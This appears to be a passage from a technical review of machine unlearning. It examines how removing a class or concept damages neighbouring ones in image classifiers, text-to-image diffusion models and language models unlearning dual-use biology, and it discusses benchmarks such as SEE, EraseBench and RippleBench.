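In *Cross-Domain Generalization in Machine Unlearning via Label-Conditioned Energy Magnitude Regularization*, Ahmed, Ahsan and Zaheer (2026) measured how close classes are with DINOv2, a separate vision model that turns images into lists of numbers. Two classes are close if their images get similar lists. The classifier in their main experiment covered 26 classes of object in photographs, sketches, clip art and paintings. It gives each image-label pair a score called an energy and picks the label with the lowest energy, so unlearning means raising the energy of the unwanted pairs. In separate runs, the team made the classifier unlearn sketches of tigers, scissors and lions.

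| Removed | Most similar retained class | Similarity | Accuracy drop on that class | Average drop over retained classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tiger | lion | 0.55 | 75% | 19 points |
| scissors | pliers | 0.78 | 46% | 19 points |
| lion | tiger | 0.56 | 9% | 15 points |

Removing the tiger class badly damaged performance on lions, but removing the lion class did little to performance on tigers, although the similarity is practically the same in both directions. Ahmed and colleagues write that the most similar class always suffers most. That can't be true when lions are removed, because the retained classes lost 15 points on average and tigers lost only 9 per cent, so at least one less similar class must have lost more. Even when tigers were removed, lions were one of 25 retained classes and accounted for only about 3 points of the 19-point average loss.

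Across those 25 classes, similarity to the tiger correlated with the drop in accuracy at r = 0.76. Ahmed and colleagues attribute most of this correlation to the lion. The rank correlation, which uses only the order of the classes and so limits the influence of one extreme case, was 0.44. Some pattern remained beyond the lion, as classes with a similarity above 0.25 lost a median of 28 per cent, compared with 11 per cent for the others.

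These runs also exaggerate the natural pattern, because the training included a term that pushes forgetting towards similar images. Without that term, r fell to 0.63 and the rank correlation to 0.36, below the roughly 0.40 needed for statistical significance at the 5 per cent level with 25 classes.

### A curve or a cliff?

These studies support a rough rule that close neighbours of the target are at greater risk than other classes, at least when the method really removes the target and does nothing special to protect them. They don't establish that damage declines smoothly with distance. Cheng and colleagues and Chakrabarti and Baranwal each compare a near group with a wider one, and two averages fit a gradual decline and a sudden drop equally well. Results for individual classes look more like a sudden drop. Damage to lions stood out when the target was tigers, and dogs were the only class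 to suffer much when the target was cats.

A ripple curve could easily hide such a drop. Suppose ten classes lie at the same distance from the target, and one loses 75 points while the other nine lose 11 each. The curve would show only the average loss, about 17 points. A symmetric distance also can't account for the difference between the lion and the tiger, because it assigns the pair a single number, while the damage was 75 per cent in one direction and 9 per cent in the other.

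ImageNet's hierarchy would allow a much finer test, which would plot the damage to other terriers, then other dogs, other carnivores and so on, out to artifacts. None of these experiments included such a plot.

### What accuracy leaves out

Measuring damage against the original model's accuracy can also mislead, because the remaining classes may become easier to recognize when there is one fewer class to confuse them with. When Ahmed and colleagues removed cats from a ten-class model, with the spreading term switched off, average accuracy on the other nine classes rose from 71.0 to 72.5 per cent. A neighbouring class could therefore be damaged even if its score doesn't change. A model retrained without the target class is a fairer comparison, but Kodge and colleagues lacked the resources to retrain on ImageNet.

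Retrained models also show what should happen to pictures of the forgotten class. In the cat experiment by Kodge and colleagues, the edited model and a retrained one both labelled many of the cats as dogs. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny (2025), in *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning*, argues that existing methods focus on lowering the probability of the forgotten class and neglect how a retrained model would divide that probability among the others. An attack can therefore detect that a class has been unlearned by examining the probabilities of neighbouring classes. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny instead trains the model to divide the probability according to how similar each remaining class is to the forgotten one. On the ten-class dataset CIFAR-10, this brought the model 46 per cent closer to a retrained one, as measured by the attack, than the best earlier method did.

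A score of zero on the target class may also mean only that the model no longer uses the label. Kim, Cha and Kim (2025), in *Are We Truly Forgetting?*, removed 100 random classes from ImageNet classifiers and compared the models' internal representations of images. With every method tested, the unlearned model's representations stayed closer to the original model's than to a retrained model's. Several methods had mainly changed the last layer, which turns the representation into a label.

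Kim and colleagues also criticise the habit of choosing classes to forget at random, because similar classes usually remain and can supply much of the same knowledge. They instead remove many related classes together, such as the 100 ImageNet classes closest to a collection of bird species, and then test how well the model's internal features still tell those species apart.

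## When an image generator forgets a concept, what happens above, below and beside it?

Researchers can test an image classifier only on the labels in its list, which usually sit at one level of a taxonomy, but they can prompt a text-to-image generator with any phrase. After removing "car" from a generator, they can ask for a red car to check for leakage, where a narrower prompt still produces the removed concept. They can also ask for a vehicle or a bus to check whether the removal damaged the broader concept or a sibling.

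Most of this work uses Stable Diffusion, an open model that starts from random noise and, guided by the prompt, subtracts a little predicted noise at each step until a picture appears. Researchers who work on generators call unlearning "concept erasure". The usual approach is to change the weights so that the target's name produces what some other phrase would have produced. Bui, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, write the shared objective as

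$$\min_{\theta'}\; \|\epsilon_{\theta'}(c_e)-\epsilon_{\theta}(c_t)\|^2 + \|\epsilon_{\theta'}(c_n)-\epsilon_{\theta}(c_n)\|^2$$

Here ε is the noise the model predicts for a phrase, θ is the original weights and θ′ is the new weights. The first term makes the erased concept c_e behave like a substitute c_t, often an empty prompt. The second keeps the output for a neutral phrase c_n unchanged. Both terms act on particular phrases, and neither includes the subtypes or neighbours of c_e.

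A second model has to identify what each generated picture shows. One common choice is CLIP, which is trained to match pictures with captions and picks the best fit from a list of labels. Another is a model that answers questions such as "Is there a car in the image?" Unless stated otherwise, the accuracies below are the percentage of pictures in which the second model found what the prompt asked for.

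### Vehicle, car and red car

*Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Saha, Saha and colleagues, 2025) introduces SEE (Side Effect Evaluation), the most complete test that uses a hierarchy. It covers 79 everyday objects in 11 superclasses. Each prompt names one object, with or without a size (small, medium, large), a colour (red, green, blue) and a material (wooden, rubber, metallic). Because each attribute can be left out, it has four options, which gives 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 prompts per object and 5,056 in all. The team generated four pictures per prompt, or 20,224 for each model.

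The erase set consists of the target and everything below it, and the preserve set is everything else. For "vehicle", the erase set covers eight objects and 512 prompts. For "car" it has 64 prompts, and for "red car" it has 16. The target's ancestors belong to the preserve set, so a model made to forget "red car" should still be able to draw a car.

Saha and colleagues found failures at each level of this small family. After "vehicle" was erased, the model could still draw cars and red cars, and after "car" was erased, it could still draw red cars. Both failures are leakage. Erasing "red car" made pictures of red buses worse, which is collateral damage. A test limited to the erased concept and a few unrelated objects would have missed all three failures.

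They compared six methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4. UCE, RECE and, in part, MACE calculate new weights for the layers that connect the text to the picture. ESD and AdvUnlearn train the model further, and SPM adds a small module. The table gives the percentages measured with CLIP.

| Method | Erase set (should be low) | Preserve set (should be high) |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 92.7 | 92.2 |
| UCE | 30.0 | 66.9 |
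| RECE | 23.1 | 57.6 |
| MACE | 28.7 | 55.5 |
| AdvUnlearn | 24.7 | 54.9 |
| ESD | 32.8 | 53.9 |
| SPM | 34.4 | 53.3 |

UCE did the least damage, but it still failed on a third of what it should have kept. SPM had both the most leakage and the most damage, so the methods did not simply trade one failure for the other. The results don't depend much on the checker or the model version. Three question-answering models gave figures within three points of CLIP's, and four of the methods scored within about one point of these results on two other versions of Stable Diffusion.

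SEE measures the distance between two phrases in two ways. One is the similarity between CLIP's numerical representations of them. The other is the number of attributes that must be added, removed or changed to get from one to the other, so "small red car" is two steps from "car". The hierarchy determines which set a prompt belongs to, but neither measure counts links in it. The first measure is also not independent of the generator, because Stable Diffusion uses a CLIP text encoder to process prompts.

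Accuracy rose with distance from the target in both sets, which means less damage to distant concepts in the preserve set but more leakage in the erase set. For example, every method stopped the generator from drawing "a bird", but none stopped it from drawing a red bird.

Erasing a concept can sharply reduce accuracy on a closely related one. After four of the methods each erased "cup", CLIP found cups in fewer than 10 per cent of the pictures that should have contained one. Accuracy on "wine glass" also fell, from 91 per cent to between 41 and 47 per cent.

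Saha and colleagues also tried prompts that name two objects. After "couch" has been erased from a model, a request for a blue couch and a potted plant can produce a blue plant. The attribute appeared on the wrong object in 35 per cent of pictures before erasure and in 52 to 61 per cent afterwards. They call this attribute leakage. It is a kind of collateral damage, because the plant was not the target of the erasure.

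### Subclasses that outlive their superclass

Leakage was worst when the target was a whole superclass. The team erased each of the 11 superclasses in turn, prompted the generator for its subclasses with and without attributes, and checked whether the images still showed something from the superclass.

| Erased superclass | Before (%) | After, range over six methods (%) |
|---|---|---|
| vehicle | 95.7 | 91.6–95.4 |
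| furniture | 97.0 | 89.4–97.0 |
| animal | 92.6 | 89.7–94.8 |
| outdoor | 91.0 | 88.9–93.3 |
| food | 94.3 | 87.9–93.8 |
| appliance | 91.0 | 87.8–91.0 |
| sports | 88.3 | 81.0–84.8 |
| electronic | 86.0 | 78.6–81.2 |
| accessory | 91.7 | 75.4–81.6 |
| kitchen | 94.5 | 58.9–66.1 |
| indoor | 86.0 | 57.4–62.2 |

In their summary, Saha and colleagues report evasion in more than 80 per cent of cases across six categories, but their detailed figures show seven categories above 80 per cent for every method. For vehicles, furniture and animals, erasing the superclass had little or no effect on its subclasses.

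Erasing "vehicle" probably leaves bicycles intact because the methods act on a phrase. They change what "vehicle" produces, but the prompt "a bicycle" doesn't contain that word, and nothing in the procedure connects the two. People who ask for the removal of vehicles presumably want the objects gone, whatever word the prompt uses. If the forget set contained only prompts with the word "vehicle", the erasure would appear to succeed.

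The two lowest rows need some care, because several of these superclasses aren't kinds. A fork is not a kind of kitchen, and a clock is not a kind of indoor. It's therefore unclear what a model that has properly lost "indoor" should do when someone asks for a clock. The finding is firmest for vehicle, animal, food, furniture and appliance, which do name kinds, and there the subclasses survived at about 88 per cent or better with every method. (Even so, the furniture group includes potted plants.)

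An obvious remedy is to erase everything below the target as well. When the team tried to erase "couch" by removing all 63 of its variants at once, the models still produced couch-like objects. Removing the variants one after another worked better, though two of the six methods still produced something like a couch. The comparison measures only how well the target disappears, not the damage that erasing many concepts does elsewhere.

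### Kittens and tigers

*Erasing More Than Intended?* (Amara, Humayun and colleagues, 2025) introduces EraseBench, which covers over 100 concepts. The team chose them with the help of a language model and ImageNet's hierarchy, and people then removed those that generators drew badly. Each target comes with paraphrases, which should disappear with it, and similar concepts, which should stay. The benchmark has four parts: objects that look alike, artists with similar styles, "subset-superset" relations, and pairs that people often mention together, such as sun and moon.

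The names of these groups don't quite match positions in a tree. The "paraphrases" of "cat" are kitten, tabby and British shorthair, which are mostly narrower kinds of cat, so the paraphrase scores for objects largely measure leakage to descendants. The "subset-superset" part consists mostly of siblings, such as goldfish and guppy or latte and espresso, though it also pairs emerald with violin, presumably by mistake. Its scores therefore mostly measure damage to siblings.

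For "cat", Amara and colleagues give separate results for each concept, which the table shows as percentages. Receler, which was not in the SEE comparison, inserts small "eraser" layers and trains them against prompts designed to bring the target back.

| Method | Cat | Kitten | Tabby | British shorthair | Lynx | Tiger | Panther |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 100 | 100 | 99 | 90 | 94 | 100 | 84 |
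| ESD | 14 | 29 | 38 | 47 | 75 | 94 | 42 |
| UCE | 47 | 73 | 56 | 64 | 69 | 90 | 68 |
| Receler | 5 | 2 | 5 | 14 | 12 | 27 | 15 |
| MACE | 7 | 31 | 18 | 45 | 69 | 86 | 45 |
| AdvUnlearn | 19 | 87 | 19 | 37 | 74 | 99 | 77 |

Receler removed almost all the kittens, but also most of the tigers. AdvUnlearn kept both. MACE came closer to removing the kittens while keeping the tigers, but it left 45 per cent of the British shorthairs and lost nearly half of the panthers. Hot-air balloons and houses, the unrelated concepts in this test, stayed at 100 per cent with every method.

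Averages over ten such targets show the same tension. Four of the methods cut accuracy on similar objects from 85 per cent to between 64 and 66. UCE kept it at 83 but left accuracy on the target at 42 per cent and on the paraphrases at 68. In the subset-superset part, accuracy on the related concepts fell from 92.1 per cent to 66.9 with MACE, 60.1 with AdvUnlearn and 36.7 with Receler.

The unedited model produced a recognisable seal in 53 per cent of pictures. The figure rose to 68 per cent after ESD was used to erase the concept, 74 per cent after UCE and 67 per cent after MACE. "Seal" can also mean a stamp, so the erasure may have weakened the stamp sense rather than the animal one, though Amara and colleagues do not discuss this.

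They tested whether a better retain set helps by adding tigers, panthers and other close relatives to it when erasing "cat". In their example pictures, the relatives partly recovered, but the cat also gradually returned as they protected more relatives. Adding unrelated concepts such as houses and boats did not prevent the damage.

Accuracy alone understates the damage to neighbours, because a concept can pass the check for presence and still look worse than before. A model trained on human ratings scored pictures for visible flaws, with higher scores meaning fewer flaws. In the "cat" test, three methods lowered the score from 88 to between 72 and 75. Eleven people also compared 50 pairs of pictures of concepts meant to survive, and they tended to prefer the unedited model's.

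### The five nearest breeds

Thakral, Glaser and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion-based Foundation Models*, used neighbours much closer to the target. They worked with collections of dog breeds, flowers and bird species, and chose neighbours by appearance instead of using a hierarchy such as WordNet. Each target's neighbours are the five classes most similar to it. The similarity measure resembles the one Ahmed and colleagues used for classifiers, but it compares images generated by the model itself.

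In each cell below, the first number is the percentage of target pictures in which a classifier no longer recognised the target, and the second is the classifier's accuracy on the five neighbours. Both should be high. FMN and CA are two more methods, and FADE is the team's own.

| Method | Welsh springer spaniel | Blanket flower | Blue jay |
|---|---|---|---|
| FMN | 99 / 0 | 63 / 1 | 100 / 0 |
| Receler | 100 / 2 | 100 / 1 | 100 / 1 |
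| ESD | 100 / 20 | 100 / 4 | 100 / 15 |
| UCE | 98 / 42 | 99 / 61 | 100 / 32 |
| CA | 63 / 67 | 27 / 79 | 69 / 61 |
| SPM | 58 / 65 | 54 / 84 | 85 / 80 |
| FADE | 100 / 93 | 100 / 91 | 100 / 97 |

The older methods that reliably removed the target also removed most, or at least a large share, of its neighbouring concepts. CA and SPM kept more of the neighbours but often left much of the target intact.

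The same methods look far better on Imagenette, a set of ten ImageNet classes with little in common, such as church, golf ball and parachute. After ESD removed another spaniel, the English springer, accuracy on the other classes was 69 per cent, down from 86 per cent in the unedited model. Accuracy on the five nearest relatives of the Welsh springer was 20 per cent. A retain set like Imagenette has no classes close to the target, so accuracy on it doesn't measure this damage.

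Thakral and colleagues also plotted accuracy on neighbouring concepts against their similarity to the target. For most methods, accuracy began to fall once similarity passed 70 per cent. ESD and FMN failed at about 78 per cent, Receler at 80 and SPM above 90. The drop seems sudden rather than gradual, at a threshold that varies by method.

FADE protects the neighbours with a penalty on any change in the noise that the model predicts for them:

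$$L_{\text{adj}} = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{x \in A}\|\epsilon_{\theta'}(x)-\epsilon_{\theta}(x)\|^2$$

A is the set of neighbours. Other terms in the loss push the target away from its old output and towards that of a neutral concept. The main test scores the same five neighbours that training protected. Cheng and colleagues' repair for classifiers has the same weakness. A further test on the ten nearest classes also favoured FADE, which partly answers the objection.

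The team combined erasure and retention into one score, their harmonic mean. FADE scored between 95 and 99 on the nine targets when a classifier judged the pictures, but 59 when 40 volunteers did. The next best method scored 49 with the volunteers. Similar breeds are hard for people to tell apart, and the volunteers may not have been able to see some of the details the classifier used.

### Mostly local damage, with exceptions

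The studies so far chose some neighbours for each target and tested those. Bui and colleagues instead measured how erasing each of 25 ImageNet concepts affected all 25. The concepts form five groups: dogs, vehicles, musical instruments, buildings and devices. Each group has one anchor and four classes that a classifier often confused with it. With 500 pictures per concept, the team computed

$$\Delta(c_e,c_j) = G_0(c_j) - G_{c_e}(c_j)$$

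where G₀(c_j) is how often the original model produces concept c_j and G with the subscript c_e is how often it does so after losing c_e.

Most values in the resulting grid were close to zero. Erasing the English springer sharply reduced the other dogs but hardly affected the fire engines and trombones. The damage was also asymmetric, as it was between lions and tigers in the classifier experiments.

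Two concepts, "bell cote" (a small structure for hanging church bells) and "oboe", broke the pattern by getting worse whatever the team erased, including Taylor Swift and Van Gogh. The unedited model already drew both unreliably, succeeding roughly 60 per cent of the time, compared with nearly 100 per cent for most other concepts. On Stable Diffusion 2.1, the two vulnerable concepts were "bell cote" and "projector". Concepts that a model draws unreliably can therefore be at risk at any distance from the target, so a ripple curve needs to show each concept's starting accuracy as well as its distance.

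The SEE leakage results are also hard to interpret without the unedited model's scores. Saha and colleagues list fork, bed and toaster among the easiest objects to erase, and car, couch and teddy bear among the hardest. But there was much less to remove for the first three, on which the unedited model scored only 37 to 38 per cent, compared with over 95 per cent on the others.

How local the damage looks also depends on the measure. Bui and colleagues counted a concept as present if it was among a classifier's top five predictions, a lenient test under which a picture of a vaguely spaniel-like dog can still count as a spaniel. When they used only the top prediction or the classifier's confidence, nearby concepts were still affected most, but there were also weaker effects on distant ones.

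SEE's results imply that erasing an object also damages many distant concepts. Each object has at most nine siblings among the 78 other objects, so destroying all its siblings and nothing else would lower preserve accuracy by about 11 points at most. Accuracy actually fell by 25 to 39 points, so most of the loss must lie outside the target's superclass. For example, models that had "green broccoli" erased could no longer produce a green handbag. EraseBench tests four of the same methods, but its balloons and houses stayed intact, which suggests little distant damage. This may be because its unrelated concepts are few and easy, whereas SEE's prompts include things like small red wooden giraffes, which may be easier to damage. That is only a guess, because the unedited model handled about 92 per cent of SEE's prompts.

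### The substitute matters

Bui and colleagues then kept the target fixed and varied the concept that replaced it, trying a synonym, two siblings, a broader category, two unrelated concepts and the empty prompt.

Replacing the target with a synonym did the least damage but hardly erased it. Unrelated concepts did about as much damage as the empty prompt. Replacing the target with a sibling, such as "English springer" with "Clumber spaniel", worked best in all five groups. Replacing "English springer" with its parent, "dog", still harmed the related breeds, and in three groups the parent also erased the target less completely.

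Their own method, AGE, searches for a suitable substitute during training. They tested it by erasing five Imagenette classes together and checking the other five. On the lenient top-five measure, the kept classes scored 95.6 per cent, against 79.9 for the best earlier method and 97.6 for the unedited model. AGE erased the target classes about as completely as that earlier method did.

Erasing all 25 concepts at once weakened locality. The test covered 25 similar concepts, chosen with the help of the ImageNet hierarchy, and 50 unrelated ones. With ESD, the similar concepts lost about 36 points on average and the unrelated ones about 19. UCE scored 100 per cent on erasure, but it produced almost nothing recognisable in any category. The version of AGE that best balanced erasing the targets with preserving other concepts lost about 7 points on similar concepts and 4 on unrelated ones, but it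 left three quarters of the pictures of "erased" buildings recognisable.

### Damage to the parent

Mass erasure can also damage the parent concept. *Mass Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models with Concept Hierarchy* (Tu, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model's pictures of "person" deteriorate as more celebrities are erased. Part of a classifier's drop in accuracy on a parent concept follows directly from its errors on the erased children. This explains less of a generator's decline, because a picture of any remaining kind of bird is a correct response to "a bird".

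Their method, published in January 2026, uses a hierarchy for the removal itself. They cluster the targets by similarity and ask a language model to name a parent for each cluster, so that jay, macaw and bald eagle go under "bird". Each group then shares one small set of new parameters. If a layer originally turns an input h into Wh, the edited layer computes

$$o = Wh + ABh$$

They fix B in advance to be orthogonal to the directions that describe the parent, and train only A. For an input h made up of those directions, Bh is zero, so the output stays the same whatever A becomes. Merging the groups into one set of weights at the end preserves this property only approximately.

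In the main test, they erased 30 objects, 30 celebrities and four terms for sexual content at once. They then measured accuracy on the erased concepts, accuracy on 100 other objects and 100 other celebrities, the quality of pictures of the parent concepts, and the quality of pictures for 10,000 unrelated captions. The table covers the first three measures, and its first three columns of figures are percentages. ESD-u is a variant of ESD.

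| Method | Erased objects | Kept objects | Kept celebrities | Parents (CLIP score) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FMN | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 22.32 |
| ESD-u | 1.3 | 7.6 | 0.5 | 22.05 |
| UCE | 7.8 | 47.9 | 73.6 | 24.81 |
| MACE | 9.2 | 50.6 | 78.5 | 25.51 |
| SPM | 65.0 | 63.5 | 78.5 | 26.00 |
| Tu and colleagues' method | 4.2 | 65.0 | 83.4 | 26.09 |

The new method removed nearly all the objects it was meant to erase and scored highest on everything it was meant to keep. Its accuracy on the kept objects was still well below the unedited model's score of about 97 per cent on the full list of objects.

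Erasing concepts in one domain also reduced accuracy in an unrelated one. After MACE erased ten objects, accuracy on the kept objects was 92.9 per cent. When it also erased ten celebrities, accuracy on the same objects was 81.3 per cent, and with 20 of each erased it was 59.1 per cent. The corresponding figures for the new method were 93.4, 87.0 and 73.9 per cent.

The parent score is the hardest to interpret. It is a CLIP score, which measures how well a picture matches its caption, and its useful range here is narrow. FMN scored 22.32 even though it often produced only noise. The 0.58-point gap between MACE and the new method is about 15 per cent of the gap between FMN's score and the best score.

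The score also can't detect leakage through the parent concept. If a model that has supposedly lost macaws responds to "a bird" with a macaw, the picture matches the caption and scores well. A test would have to check pictures generated for the parent concept for each erased child concept to catch this.

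## How far does damage reach when a language model unlearns dangerous biology?

A language model can answer questions on far more concepts than anyone could list by hand, so a graded test needs an automatic way to find the target's neighbours and write questions about them. *RippleBench* (2025) uses Wikipedia for both. It takes the topics of WMDP's biology questions, ranks Wikipedia articles by their similarity to each topic, and has a language model write questions from those articles. Comparing a model's answers before and after unlearning gives a ripple curve that runs from the hazardous topics to subjects as remote as lists of films.

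The first version was an anonymous workshop submission with 49,247 distinct questions. The December 2025 version has 352,961, and a later revision added a second measure of distance, tests on more base models and a study with human raters.

### Damage, distance and ripple

RippleBench rests on three definitions. The change in performance on a concept c is the model's accuracy on questions about c before unlearning, minus its accuracy afterwards:

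$$\Delta(c) = A_{\text{before}}(c) - A_{\text{after}}(c)$$

A positive value is a loss. Bui and colleagues used the same kind of subtraction for image generators.

The semantic distance d(s, c) measures how far the concept c lies from a seed s, which is one of the topics in the removal target. The definition doesn't specify how to calculate it. The team names path length in a knowledge graph as a valid choice, which would be close to counting links in WordNet. They instead calculated distances by comparing the text of Wikipedia articles, so the test doesn't use a taxonomy.

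The ripple effect at distance k is the average change over all concepts at that distance. If P_k is the set of all pairs of a seed and a concept that lie k apart, then

$$R(k) = \frac{1}{|P_k|}\sum_{(s,c)\in P_k}\Delta(c)$$

Plotting R against k gives the ripple curve. The sum runs over pairs, so a concept that is a neighbour of several seeds is counted several times.

### From a WMDP question to a ripple question

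The team built the test in four steps.

1. A language model reads each WMDP biology question and names its topic. A question about anthrax toxin, for instance, gives the topic "Bacillus anthracis". The topic has to be specific enough to lead to the right neighbours and general enough to have a Wikipedia article. The 1,273 WMDP questions gave 584 distinct seed topics.
2. A search tool called WikiRAG retrieves the 1,000 Wikipedia articles most similar to each seed.
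3. A language model extracts a list of key facts from each article.
4. A language model turns the facts into five multiple-choice questions per article, each with four options and one correct answer.

The workshop version gives one harmless example of these steps. From the seed "viral evolution", the search finds an article on Adnaviria, a group of viruses. One extracted fact is that these viruses infect archaea (single-celled organisms distinct from bacteria) that live in acid. The finished question is what kind of organism they infect, and the wrong options include bacteria that prefer moderate temperatures.

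The full test covers 70,706 topics, with roughly 2,700 questions at each distance. Nobody could write that many questions by hand, and the same procedure would work for any other target that Wikipedia covers. However, errors in any of its four steps directly affect the curve.

### Search rank and cosine similarity

WikiRAG relies on embeddings, which are lists of numbers like those that Ahmed and colleagues used to compare images, but made from the text of each article. The usual way to compare two lists u and v is cosine similarity:

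$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

Cosine similarity equals 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. Subtracting it from 1 gives the cosine distance. The other measure is search rank, an article's position when all articles are sorted by their similarity to the seed. Rank shows the order of the articles but not how much their similarities differ.

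The team illustrates rank with the topic "Influenza B virus".

| Rank | Description | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0–10 | core | influenza, influenza A virus, H3N2 |
| 10–50 | near or dual-use | avian influenza, viral pneumonia, coinfection |
| 50–100 | adjacent | rhinovirus, enterovirus, human metapneumovirus |
| 100–250 | same sub-domain | virus-like particle, positive-strand RNA virus |
| 250–500 | general biomedical | herd immunity, DNA sequencing, *Journal of Virology* |
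| 500 and above | unrelated | lists of films, Berkeley DB (database software) |

The order is mostly sensible, but it mixes relations that a taxonomy separates. Influenza A is a sibling of influenza B, positive-strand RNA viruses are a different branch of virology, viral pneumonia is a possible consequence of infection, and the *Journal of Virology* is a periodical. Like the WordNet measures, rank doesn't distinguish narrower concepts from broader ones, and here there is no tree to show which concept is broader.

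The unrelated entries also appear surprisingly early. English Wikipedia has far more than 500 articles about viruses and infections, so a good search would not return lists of films so soon. The far end of the scale seems to contain a fair amount of search noise as well as truly distant topics.

Rank has another fault, similar to the uneven density of WordNet. Influenza has many related articles, so one at rank 400 may still be closely related to it. The Hadza people of Tanzania have fewer, so articles may already be going off topic at rank 50. Yet the curve averages all seeds at the same rank. This unevenness also makes rank asymmetric. A minor virus may have influenza among its closest neighbours but be hundreds of places down influenza's list.

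Cosine distance treats crowded and sparse subjects more evenly, but its scale is hard to read. In the workshop version's plot for the seed "Anthrax", scores fall from about 0.78 for articles such as "Anthrax weaponization" to about 0.68 near rank 1,000, where the neighbours include "List of years in politics". Only about 0.1 separates nearly identical articles from irrelevant ones, so small errors in the embedding could easily move a topic a long way along this scale.

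Words with several senses cause errors in both measures, as they did in WordNet. "Agent Orange" is both a herbicide used by the US military and a punk rock band, and the search returns articles connected with each. In another case, a WMDP question got the topic "Aerosol science", and its nearest neighbours included a medieval Indian dynasty and an algorithm for ranking web pages. The team found such failures in fewer than 1 per cent of the cases they reviewed by hand.

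### Eight methods on one model

The team took all the unlearned models from *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025), which applied eight methods to Llama3-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to remove knowledge of dual-use biology. Che and colleagues released the models on the page *LLM GAT* (2025), which lists their scores on three ordinary tests. MT-Bench, in the last column, grades long written answers from 1 to 10. The other two columns show the percentage of correct answers, where guessing would score 25%.

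| Method | How it works | WMDP biology | MMLU | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | | 70 | 64 | 7.8 |
| GradDiff | raises error on forget text, lowers it on retain text | 25 | 52 | 1.3 |
| TAR | trains against simulated attempts to undo the removal | 28 | 54 | 1.2 |
| RMU | scrambles activations on hazardous text | 26 | 59 | 6.8 |
| RMU+LAT | RMU, trained while an adversary disturbs the activations | 32 | 60 | 7.1 |
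| RepNoise | makes activations on harmful text resemble random noise | 29 | 59 | 7.1 |
| ELM | trains the model to write as if it lacked expertise | 24 | 59 | 7.6 |
| RR | redirects activations to unrelated directions | 26 | 61 | 7.6 |
| PB&J | projects activations to remove the target | 31 | 63 | 7.8 |

ELM is the method that Gandikota and colleagues applied to Zephyr-7B.

On RippleBench, the original model's accuracy stays high at every distance. All eight unlearned models lose the most accuracy near the target and less further out, though some loss remains beyond rank 50. The ELM model's accuracy rises smoothly with distance. RMU+LAT, RR and PB&J lose less near the target, and RR and PB&J almost match the original model far from the target. GradDiff and TAR fall more than 25 per cent below the original model near the target and stay well below it at all distances.

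The curves for GradDiff and TAR probably have little to do with biology. Che and colleagues note that these two models often struggled with basic fluency, and their MT-Bench scores are close to the floor. A model that can hardly write a coherent answer will do worse on any subject. The two models' curves therefore combine a true ripple, which is the extra loss that spreads from the target to its neighbours, with a general loss that doesn't depend on distance from the target.

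The same figures weaken a claim in the workshop version, which cites Che and colleagues as evidence that unlearning causes minimal loss on unrelated tests such as MMLU. The claim is fair for PB&J, which lost one point, and perhaps for RR, which lost three. But GradDiff lost 12 points and TAR lost 10, so the usual retain set already showed damage in the two worst models. RippleBench adds more information about the other six, whose MMLU scores all lie between 59 and 63 even though their curves differ.

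The workshop version also describes a trade-off, in which methods that do better at forgetting WMDP cause a stronger ripple. The comparison between methods supports this only in part. RMU+LAT and PB&J forget least and cause moderate damage, as the trade-off would predict. But RR scores 26 per cent on WMDP, about the same as GradDiff, and does far less damage elsewhere. TAR forgets slightly less than RR and does far more. (Che and colleagues list each method's best checkpoint, and other checkpoints could give a different picture.)

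### The curve moves during training

Che and colleagues saved each model at eight evenly spaced points during unlearning. The RippleBench team tested all of these checkpoints, so their results show how a ripple develops.

With RMU, accuracy falls steadily across checkpoints. With ELM, accuracy near the target drops sharply at first, then partly recovers as training continues. GradDiff also declines steeply and later partly recovers, and an intermediate checkpoint is sometimes better than a later one. A ranking of methods can therefore depend on when each team stopped training, since an early ELM checkpoint would look much less selective than the final one.

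The team compared accuracy at ranks 1, 50 and 500 across the checkpoints and found that models which lost more near the target also tended to lose more far away. This is firmer evidence for a trade-off than the WMDP scores, because the near and far accuracies both come from generated questions. ELM's partial recovery shows that further training can repair some of the earlier damage, so the trade-off doesn't make collateral damage inevitable.

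The individual curves also rise and fall at the same ranks, whatever the method, because some ranks happen to contain harder questions. Subtracting the original model's score at each rank, as the definition of Δ requires, removes much of this shared pattern. In plots of raw accuracy, a reader could easily mistake a few hard questions for damage.

### The bomb next door

The eight models score between 24 and 32 per cent on the original WMDP questions, close to guessing, but much higher on RippleBench's own questions about the same or the nearest topics. RippleBench calls this gap the "bomb next door" and concludes that WMDP overstates how much a model has forgotten. It suggests that the methods suppress particular surface forms rather than the underlying concepts, and that ambiguous words such as "mole", which has different meanings in chemistry and zoology, create misleading neighbours.

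If this reading is right, the gap is leakage on a large scale. Several details of the experiment make it less certain.

Che and colleagues used 1,600 passages from biology papers as the forget text, not the WMDP questions themselves, although RippleBench's statement that the models forget the exact WMDP items suggests otherwise. The models therefore lost the ability to answer questions they had not seen in training, which is already some generalisation. The retain text was up to 1,600 passages from Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles. RippleBench's questions also come from Wikipedia, so training may have protected the kind of material that RippleBench tests. That would raise the scores on topics next to the target and make collateral damage look smaller than it is.

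Some questions about hazardous topics are harmless. A Wikipedia article on anthrax, for example, covers the history of the disease and the animals that catch it. A developer would presumably want the model to keep such facts, so a correct answer about them isn't leakage. WMDP selects questions for their closeness to real hazards, while RippleBench's questions cover whatever facts a language model picked from the topic's Wikipedia article, so the two sets can test different knowledge of the same topic.

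Some of the gap may come from how unevenly RippleBench's correct answers are spread across the four letters. The correct option is B in 37.6 per cent of cases and C in 44.1 per cent, but A in only 10.2 per cent and D in 8.1 per cent. A model that had lost all relevant knowledge and picked at random between B and C would score about 41 per cent on RippleBench and 25 per cent on a test with evenly spread answers, a gap of 16 points.

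The team acknowledges that the correct answers are spread unevenly across the letters but argues that this doesn't affect the measured change, because both models answer the same questions. That holds only if unlearning doesn't change a model's preference for certain letters. A damaged model that always answers C would score 44 per cent, and one that always answers A would score 10. Their ripple curves would lie 34 points apart, although neither score would reflect any knowledge.

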